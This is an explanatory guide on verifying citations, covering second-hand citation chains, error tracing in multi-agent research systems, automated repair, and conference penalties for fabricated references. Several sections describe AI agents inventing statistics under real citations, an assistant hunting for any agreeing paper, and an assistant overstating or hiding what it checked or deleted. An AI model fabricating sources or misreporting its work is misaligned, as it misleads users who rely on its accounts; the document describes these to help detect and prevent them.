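The main objection is that a researcher can read a paper closely and still copy its reference from someone else's list because that is quicker. The calculation counts this person as a non-reader, so it underestimates the share of readers. It can also overestimate that share, because people who copy a reference can add misprints of their own, and the formula then counts them as readers. The result is better evidence that about four in five references were copied than that four in five citers hadn't read the paper.

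The method also depends on misprints, which software removes. A drafting tool that copies its references from a database will get the page numbers right whether or not anyone has opened the papers. This makes the reference list more accurate, but a correct reference doesn't show whether the drafter read the source.

### The same chain inside an AI system

Deep research agents often divide the work among several models or tools. A searcher finds and condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final report. The orchestrator typically reads the researcher's notes and cites the pages named in them, like the drafter who has read Osei and cites Tanaka.

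Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find out which agent introduced an error. Instead of comparing each sentence with the original web page, they compare it with the text that the agent received. An LLM judge asks four questions in order and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the agent's input fully support the sentence? If not, the error is a hallucination.
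2. Does the input still support it without the passages that have no citation? If not, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. Does the sentence have a citation? If not, the agent dropped it.
4. Do the sentence's citations cover the sources it needs? If not, they are insufficient.

To trace an error, the researchers start with a sentence in the final report that its cited sources don't support. They first check whether the orchestrator's sentence matches its input. If it does, they check the agent that wrote that input in the same way, and continue until they find an error or reach an original page.

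They applied this method to three open systems, using 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench. The middle column below covers a sample of each agent's sentences, including many that did not appear in its report.

| System and agent | Sentences with a mistake | Share of errors in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia AI-Q** | | |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| Planner | 22.0% | none |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
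| Searcher, summarising several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| **MS-Agent** | | |
| Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| Reporter, which drafts the report | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| Researcher | 46.6% | none |
| Searcher, summarising one page | 0.9% | none |
| **TrajectoryKit** | | |
| Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| Researcher | 50.0% | none |
| Searcher, summarising one page | 14.9% | none |

The right-hand column probably attributes too many errors to the orchestrators. The tracing works backward from the report and stops at the most recent error, even if the claim first went wrong earlier. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is attributed to the orchestrator and the researcher's note is not checked. AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 71% of its sampled sentences, so the tracing could have missed many earlier errors.

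The kind of error also differed between systems. About 70% of the errors attributed to AI-Q's orchestrator concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors in the final reports were hallucinations, often an invented statistic attached to a real source. TrajectoryKit runs entirely on a small model, and Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the small model matters more than how the system divides the work, but they didn't test this by changing the models.

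One of their examples has the same structure as a chain of second-hand citations. A search tool summarised several pages about the US Space Force and added a commitment to share tracking data that none of the pages contained. The researcher agent repeated the commitment in its notes and linked to the pages. The orchestrator put a softer version in the report, with the same links. Both later agents represented their input faithfully, so a verifier that compared the report with the notes would have passed the sentence. Only a comparison with the web pages could reveal that the commitment was invented.

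In another example, a researcher invented a procedure for a Google Cloud product, including commands, and cited the real documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague statement about scheduling. A reader could easily have looked up the commands, but had much less to check in the vague statement.

Hirsch and colleagues also had people label 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the automated method agreed with the final human label for 76% of them. The method is therefore useful for finding a system's weak points, but not reliable enough to judge any one sentence firmly.

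They then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with excerpts from the cited pages. The other added an instruction to the orchestrator: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The share of sentences that their citations supported rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the excerpts and 69.6% with the instruction. These figures each have a standard error of three to four points, so the gains could be due to chance. The share of citations that were relevant to their sentence rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the excerpts and 91.0% with the instruction. The quality of the reports hardly changed.

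AI-Q's searcher had a low error rate of 3.8% when it only copied text, which also supports using excerpts. In a system with several agents, evidence-first drafting therefore means passing the stored passage, instead of a summary, from one agent to the next.

### Checking every step automatically

Most verifiers compare a claim only with the work cited for it. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the check to that work's own references. Its system, LAGMiD, collects the papers that the cited work cites and keeps those closest in meaning to the claim, usually ten. A language model then judges whether each citation in the chain represents the next paper faithfully, and combines these judgments into a score. To save time, the researchers also trained a smaller model of the citation network to imitate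 the language model's reasoning.

They varied the number of steps to measure how much the tracing itself helped. The scores below are AUC values, which give the chance that the method rates a random bad citation as more suspicious than a random sound one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Steps followed | RED | S2ORC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the cited work only) | 0.836 | 0.721 |
| 2 | 0.854 | 0.768 |
| 3 | 0.847 | 0.745 |
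| 4 | 0.822 | 0.731 |

The gain from a second step is small. RED's test set has only 50 citations, so a rise of 0.018 could easily be due to chance. S2ORC's test set is larger, with 712 citations, and the gain there is 0.047, but the paper gives the one-step score as 0.751 elsewhere, which would cut the gain to 0.017. Longer chains did worse, probably because they brought in more irrelevant papers.

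These test sets are also poorly suited to measuring the value of tracing. People labelled the RED citations by whether the cited work supports the claim, not by whether the claim originated there. In S2ORC, the researchers created the bad citations by adding references to collaborators' papers, papers in the same journal, and papers from unrelated fields. None of these faults involves a claim that changed as authors repeated it. LAGMiD may be better at finding such changes than the scores suggest, but nobody has shown this yet.

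Tracing is also slow. The small model was about 10 times faster than a language model that checked only the cited work and about 100 times faster than one that followed the chain, so following the chain takes roughly ten times as long as checking only the cited work. It makes more sense to trace only the claims that look second-hand.

### When repetition makes a false reference look real

Authors can also copy a reference from one paper to another without opening the cited work, even if that work doesn't exist. Suppose a model invents a paper and an author cites it. Google Scholar may then create an entry for the title from that citation alone. A second author finds the entry and copies it, and the invented paper now has two citations. A third author who looks it up sees a title that other researchers have apparently used.

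Some automated checks make the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues, for example, accept a title as real if several papers cite it. This rule avoids rejecting some real books and reports that appear in databases only through the papers that cite them. But they also found that the rate of entries with citations but no traceable publication has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied. As more of these entries gain a second or third citation, the rule will accept more fabricated references, and later estimates that use it will miss more of them.

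For an entry of this kind, it helps to look up when the earliest citing paper appeared. If that was before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a language model probably didn't invent the reference, although people have invented references too. If all the citing papers are recent, their number is very weak evidence that the work exists, because they may have copied the reference from one another. Either way, the entry alone isn't enough to pass an existence check.

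Zhao and colleagues also warn that future models will learn from papers that contain these references. A model might then reproduce a fabricated reference from memory because it appeared several times in the training data. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

### Tracing a claim to its origin

If the evidence passage has its own citation or reads like a background remark, the checker can trace the claim as follows:

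1. Open the cited work and find the sentence that states the claim.
2. Compare it with the draft, including the population, the numbers and any hedge.
3. See whether the sentence reports the work's own data or argument, or cites another work.
4. If it cites another work, open that one and repeat the first three steps. If it cites several, follow each of them.
5. Save the sentence from each work, so that someone else can see where the claim changed.

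There are five places to stop:

| What the checker reaches | Result |
|---|---|
| The work's own data, or an original argument | This is the origin, and the draft has to agree with it |
| The claim, with no data and no citation | The claim has no known basis |
| A work that doesn't contain the claim | The chain is broken, and the last citation was wrong |
| A work the checker has already visited | The citations run in a circle |
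| A work that the checker can't open | Not checkable beyond this point |

A meta-analysis calculates its pooled figure from the results of several studies, so it counts as the origin of that figure. If the draft uses a figure from one of those studies, the checker has to consult that study.

A citation path can reach a dead end, meaning a document that doesn't make the claim or makes it without a citation. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* counts how many paths end this way. Its network for a claim about food has 764 documents but only 660 citations between them. Connecting 764 documents takes at least 763 links, so these must fall into at least 104 separate groups. Two people who start from different papers could therefore reach different supposed origins, and finding one dead end doesn't rule out a better source elsewhere.

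A chain of citations can also end outside the literature. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* traces a famous remark about the conquest of infectious disease, which many authors attribute to Stewart, to people's spoken recollections decades after the event and then to an incorrect citation. Nobody has found a transcript of the original speech. This is enough reason to stop citing Stewart for the remark, but the missing transcript is weaker evidence that he never said anything like it.

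Claims would be easier to trace if papers linked them directly to the evidence. *Micropublications* proposes a format in which each claim has a machine-readable link to the claims it depends on, down to the underlying data and methods. Without such links, anyone tracing a claim has to find the right sentence in every paper.

In this invented example of the procedure, Tanaka took the claim about chair exercises from a trial by Moreau.

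| Text | Sentence | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Moreau (2008), a trial | "In patients over 70 recovering from hip surgery, daily chair exercises may have reduced falls." | – |
| Tanaka (2014), a review | "Daily chair exercises may reduce falls in older people (Moreau, 2008)." | The restriction to hip surgery patients is gone |
| Osei (2021), a nursing guide | "Daily chair exercises reduce falls in older people (Tanaka, 2014)." | The hedge is gone |
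| The draft | "Daily chair exercises reduce falls in older people (Tanaka, 2014)." | Nothing |

The draft's sentence matches Osei's guide word for word, so a checker who had only the guide would pass it. But the draft cites Tanaka, who wrote "may reduce" in the review, so the verdict is already "partially supported". An ordinary support check would stop here, and a drafter who restored "may" would pass the check on the next attempt.

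But Tanaka's sentence cites Moreau, so the checker reads Moreau next. Moreau's trial has its own data, so the tracing can stop there. The trial included only people over 70 who were recovering from hip surgery, who may benefit from exercise in ways that healthier people don't. The hedged sentence is therefore still too broad, even though it matches the paper the draft cites.

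## What to do when a check fails or cannot be finished

Once the checker has traced the invented claim about chair exercises to Moreau's trial, one edit fixes it. The draft should cite Moreau instead of Tanaka and say that daily chair exercises may have reduced falls in patients over 70 recovering from hip surgery. For other faults, the repair depends on the verdict.

| Verdict | Repair | What to check next |
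|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Remove it and treat the claim as unsourced | Whether any real evidence bears on the claim |
| Corrupted reference | Copy the correct details from the database record | Whether the work supports the claim |
| Partially supported | Narrow the claim to what the passage says | The new wording, and any conclusion that relied on the old one |
| Not supported, because the source contradicts the claim | Rewrite the claim or drop it | What other sources found |
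| Not supported, because the source never addresses the claim | Remove the citation and treat the claim as unsourced | Whether any real evidence bears on the claim |
| Supported at second hand only | Cite the origin, or say openly whose account it is | The text of the origin |
| Not checkable | Find a readable source, or say in the text what remains unconfirmed | Whether a conclusion depends on the claim |

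A person should confirm that a reference is fabricated before anyone removes it, because lookups can fail to find old books and local reports. If a co-author supplied the reference, asking them for a copy may be quicker than searching again. Once the reference is removed, the sentence that cited it can't stay as it is, because a model that invented the paper probably wrote the claim from memory too, without evidence.

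A corrupted reference has to be corrected before the support check. If the draft's DOI led to another paper, the verifier may have downloaded that paper and checked the claim against the wrong text.

Narrowing a claim can weaken the argument built on it. In the invented example about hospital handovers, the checklist shortened stays only for patients over 75. Adding the age limit corrects the claim, but the draft then recommends the checklist for every hospital, and that recommendation now has less evidence behind it.

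When a cited source contradicts the draft, its result is also evidence about the research question. If the draft says that training reduces falls but falls increased after training in the cited trial, the drafter should report that result or drop the claim. Replacing the trial with a paper that supports the claim would hide the evidence from the reader.

If nobody could read the full paper, the drafter can make that clear in the wording, as in "According to its abstract, the trial found a 30% reduction." That is enough for a minor point. If a conclusion depends on the claim, the drafter needs to find a source that can be read in full or weaken the conclusion.

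Every repair produces a new claim-citation pair, which counts as unchecked until someone adds a new verdict to the check record.

### Searching for a paper that agrees

The main trap when repairing a citation is keeping the sentence and looking for any paper that agrees with it. Suppose a draft says, "Brighter lighting on night wards reduces medication errors (Varga, 2020)," and Varga's paper doesn't exist. The assistant searches for "brighter lighting reduces medication errors" and finds a small trial by Lindqvist that reports exactly this. (Both references are invented for this example.) It replaces Varga with Lindqvist, and the new citation passes the existence check and the support check.

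Both verdicts are correct, but two larger trials found no clear difference. The assistant never saw them because it searched only for evidence supporting the answer it already had. Neither check can reveal this, since each covers only the cited work. The draft is now more misleading than before, because anyone who follows the citation will find a real trial that supports the sentence.

If an assistant tries one paper after another until one passes, the risk of a false pass grows with each attempt. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes 12% of unsupported claim-paper pairs. If none of the papers supports the claim and the verifier's errors are independent, the chance of a false pass is 47% after five papers and 72% after ten.

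An automatic retry is safer for existence checks. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a design for academic search tools in which a script compares each citation tag with the records the search returned. If a tag matches none of them, the model must rewrite its answer. This works because the script's test has a definite answer. Retrying until an LLM judge approves would favour answers whose errors the judge misses.

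A safer order of repair starts from the question:

1. Turn the claim into a question that doesn't suggest an answer, such as "Does lighting affect medication errors on night wards?"
2. Search on that question, and choose papers by their relevance and methods, not by their results.
3. Read them, including any that disagree with the draft.
4. Rewrite the claim from what they report, or drop it.
5. Run both checks on each new pair.

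In the example, the sentence might become "One small trial found fewer medication errors under brighter lighting, but two larger trials found no clear difference." This takes longer than swapping a reference, and the search can still miss something. If nothing else depends on the sentence, deleting it is often a better use of time.

### How well automatic correction works

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomCite*, tested automatic repair on an easier problem. Their system receives an answer that cites pages of one document, along with the document itself. Models read the text and the image of each cited page, and a program then applies fixed rules:

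- If the page supports the claim, keep the citation.
- If it doesn't, look up to two pages in either direction. If one of those pages supports the claim, change the page number.
- If none does, remove the claim.
- If the text and the image conflict outright, keep the claim and flag it.

The researchers built a test of 928 citations and compared the system with their own versions of two earlier methods: CiteFix, which can only replace a citation, and RARR, which edits the statement. Precision, the share of citations that are correct, started at 34.3% for every system.

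| System | Precision after repair | Correct claims kept | Faulty citations acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtomCite with Gemini | 89.9% | 91.8% | 95.4% |
| AtomCite with Claude | 87.7% | 91.8% | 94.1% |
| AtomCite with GPT | 87.0% | 92.5% | 94.1% |
| CiteFix | 50.3% | 100% | 54.9% |
| RARR | 36.8% | 94.0% | 15.7% |

The starting figure reflects how the researchers built the test. Only 318 of the 928 citations were sound, so about two thirds were faulty, far more than in most drafts. Losing sound citations matters more when there are fewer faults to fix. In a draft with 64 sound citations and 16 faulty ones, keeping 92% of the sound ones would still mean losing about five.

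The 92% also covers only claims that cited the right page from the start. Another 362 claims were supported by the document but cited the wrong page. For about 31% of these, the right page was too far away for the system to find, so its rules required removing the claim. Some of the gain in precision therefore came from deleting true claims. When the right page was within reach, the system chose it 68% to 73% of the time. Overall, about half of the 362 claims ended up with the right page.

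Page changes were less reliable on errors that models had made on their own, where only 51% to 59% led to the intended page. Some of the other changes may have led to pages that also contained the evidence, since the answer key could be incomplete, but the rest replaced one wrong page with another. Qian and colleagues warn that a page change can give a fabricated claim a plausible source, and they advise having a person review removals when the stakes are high. CiteFix can't remove anything, so it leaves every fabricated claim in place.

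These results also don't cover rewriting, the repair that partially supported claims need. In the main test, the system either removed such claims or left them alone. The figures above exclude a version of the system that rewrites claims.

### When noisy labels reverse a ranking

Qian and colleagues also show why a published ranking of verifiers may be wrong. They collected 2,468 citations that an automatic rule had labelled as errors because the cited page wasn't among the known evidence pages. For 914 of these, at least one verifier's verdict differed from the rule's. Two people then read the 914 claims and cited pages without seeing any verdicts, and both judged 450 of the citations sound.

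Under the automatic labels, every citation in this set is an error, so a verifier gets a better score simply by flagging more. The version that read only extracted text, with no page images, flagged 44% of the 450 sound citations when it used Gemini. AtomCite flagged 5.5%. Leaving out the 109 citations on which the two readers disagreed, the published rates imply these scores:

| Labels | Text only | AtomCite |
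|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | about 89% | about 80% |
| After human review | 91.4% | 97.1% |

The abstract of *AtomCite* reports that the audit confirmed 1,909 errors, which overstates the human work. The two readers confirmed 355 among the disputed cases. The other 1,554 kept their automatic label because no verifier had disputed it, and a check of 50 found no mistakes. Any wrong labels among these probably don't affect the reversal, because all the verifiers had flagged those citations and the mistakes would count against them equally.

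These figures don't measure how well a system could repair citations by searching the literature, and Qian and colleagues don't claim they do. Their system already has the right document and only has to find a page in it. A system searching the literature has to choose among many papers, and failing to find support doesn't show that none exists. The test also didn't measure whether the system would notice a paper with the opposite result. The documents were scanned English business and legal documents, such as forms and letters, not research papers.

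### Reporting the checks to the user

An assistant that has checked a draft should tell the user which checks it ran, on what text, and what it left out. A general assurance might read:

> I checked all the citations and fixed the problems I found. The references are accurate.

The same work, reported in full:

> The draft cited 14 works in 18 places. I looked up all 14 in Crossref and OpenAlex. Twelve matched, and I corrected the year of another, Reyes (2016). I couldn't find Varga (2020) in either database or on the web, so I removed it and the sentence on ward lighting. That left 17 citations. I had the full text for 11, and ten of those support the draft as written. I limited the other claim, about shorter stays, to patients over 75, and the source supports the new wording. I had only the abstract for four. Three support the draft, but the fourth doesn't mention the 12% in your second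 paragraph. I had no text for the last two, which are behind paywalls. The 12% claim and the two claims with paywalled sources are therefore unconfirmed, and I have marked them in the draft. Another model judged whether the sources support the draft, and no person has reviewed its judgments. I did not check the figures in your table or look for papers that disagree with the draft.

The short version is defensible if "checked" means that the assistant looked up the references, but most users would think it means that the sources support the text. The assistant compared only 11 of the 17 remaining citations with a full paper. "Verified" is ambiguous in the same way.

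The full version also lists the deletion. Otherwise, an assistant could reach a perfect support rate by deleting every doubtful sentence, and the user might not notice. For the same reason, Qian and colleagues report how many correct claims their system kept.

A user in a hurry could get a one-line summary, such as "14 of 17 citations confirmed (3 from abstracts only), 3 unconfirmed." Software should take these counts from its log and the stored verdicts, not from the model's description of its checks.

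### What a fabricated reference can now cost

In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, posted the rule in a thread on X, and Tay notes that the rule had no formal page on arXiv's site. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check the output. Such evidence includes hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to revise a summary. Dietterich said that after the ban, arXiv will take an author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them.

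ArXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026) in July. He said the peer-review condition applies "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically ends after three papers that meet it. ArXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and readers' complaints. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. If a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves the main penalty to the collaboration and may suspend the person who submitted the paper.

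In November, before it had finished reviewing papers for 2026, the AI conference ICLR (2025) said it would reject without further review, or desk reject, any paper that made extensive undisclosed use of a language model. To check references, ICLR (2026) used a program that extracted them from each submission and searched several databases and the web. The program had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it would flag a real reference if the authors had translated its title into English. Area chairs therefore reviewed the flags, and the program chairs then checked them all again, so at least three people examined each flagged submission. ICLR desk rejected every submission with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal.

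ICLR desk rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions for violations of all kinds. Its account shows that the human review was necessary, but ICLR doesn't report how many of the rejected submissions had false references or how many flags were wrong, so we can't tell how much work the review saved or caused.

The language-technology conference ACL acted later in the process. ACL (2026) reports that its final checks found over 100 accepted papers with citations to works that don't exist. After experts confirmed the automated flags, the conference rejected the papers, even though some authors may already have planned their travel. It did so whether a person or a model had invented the reference. ACL later added that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

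### Strict penalties and human review

After GPTZero found false references in 53 accepted NeurIPS papers, Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, asked whether conferences should retract such papers or allow corrections. Correction is appealing when one reference is wrong, but deleting the reference leaves the claim unsourced, so a fair correction must also address the claim.

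A fabricated reference shows that nobody compared the claim with that source, because there was nothing to read. This gives a reviewer good reason to check everything else, but it doesn't show that the paper's data are false. In Topaz's case, an editing tool inserted the reference without his noticing. Dietterich argues for severity, saying that unchecked output "means we can't trust anything in the paper", but that goes too far for a single reference.

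Deterrence is a stronger argument. In a post quoted by Economist Writing Every Day (2026), Sigurðsson wrote that the extra penalties are largely meant to stop people from repeatedly submitting egregious papers. Anna Abalkina, a research-integrity campaigner quoted by Times Higher Education, says research has many rules but few ways to enforce them. She expects the ban to mainly affect paper mills, businesses that produce papers for sale.

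Critics quoted in Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) think the penalty is out of proportion. The economist James Miller asked how an author could verify a citation in a language they don't know. This is a reasonable objection to making every co-author check what every source says, but a much weaker objection to making them check that each source exists, since a database lookup doesn't require reading the paper. Luca Ambrogioni, who works on AI, objected to a permanent penalty for one sloppy mistake. The three-paper limit that Sigurðsson later described addresses much of that objection, if arXiv applies it consistently.

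Enforcing a penalty may be harder to get right than setting its severity. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that thousands of arXiv papers a year may contain hallucinated references. arXiv's staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals if it pursued all of them, but authors would have little reason to change their habits if it pursued only a few.

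A person has to confirm an automated flag before anyone acts on it, whatever the penalty, because the flag is in effect an accusation. In Tay's informal test of 100 references from two academic search tools, all seven references that the checker marked as particularly suspicious were real works. The causes included missing DOIs, titles that had changed between versions, and an export that had shortened "Cite Unseen" to "Unseen". One small test of one checker can't establish a general error rate, but in the larger test by Kim and colleagues, even the best verifier's flags would be right only about a third of the time if 2% of references were faulty.

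A conference can impose a strict penalty and still require this confirmation. It should also tell the authors which detail failed and let them answer before it rejects their paper. An author who has kept a copy of each source could then clear up a flag on a translated title by sending the first page of the cited paper.
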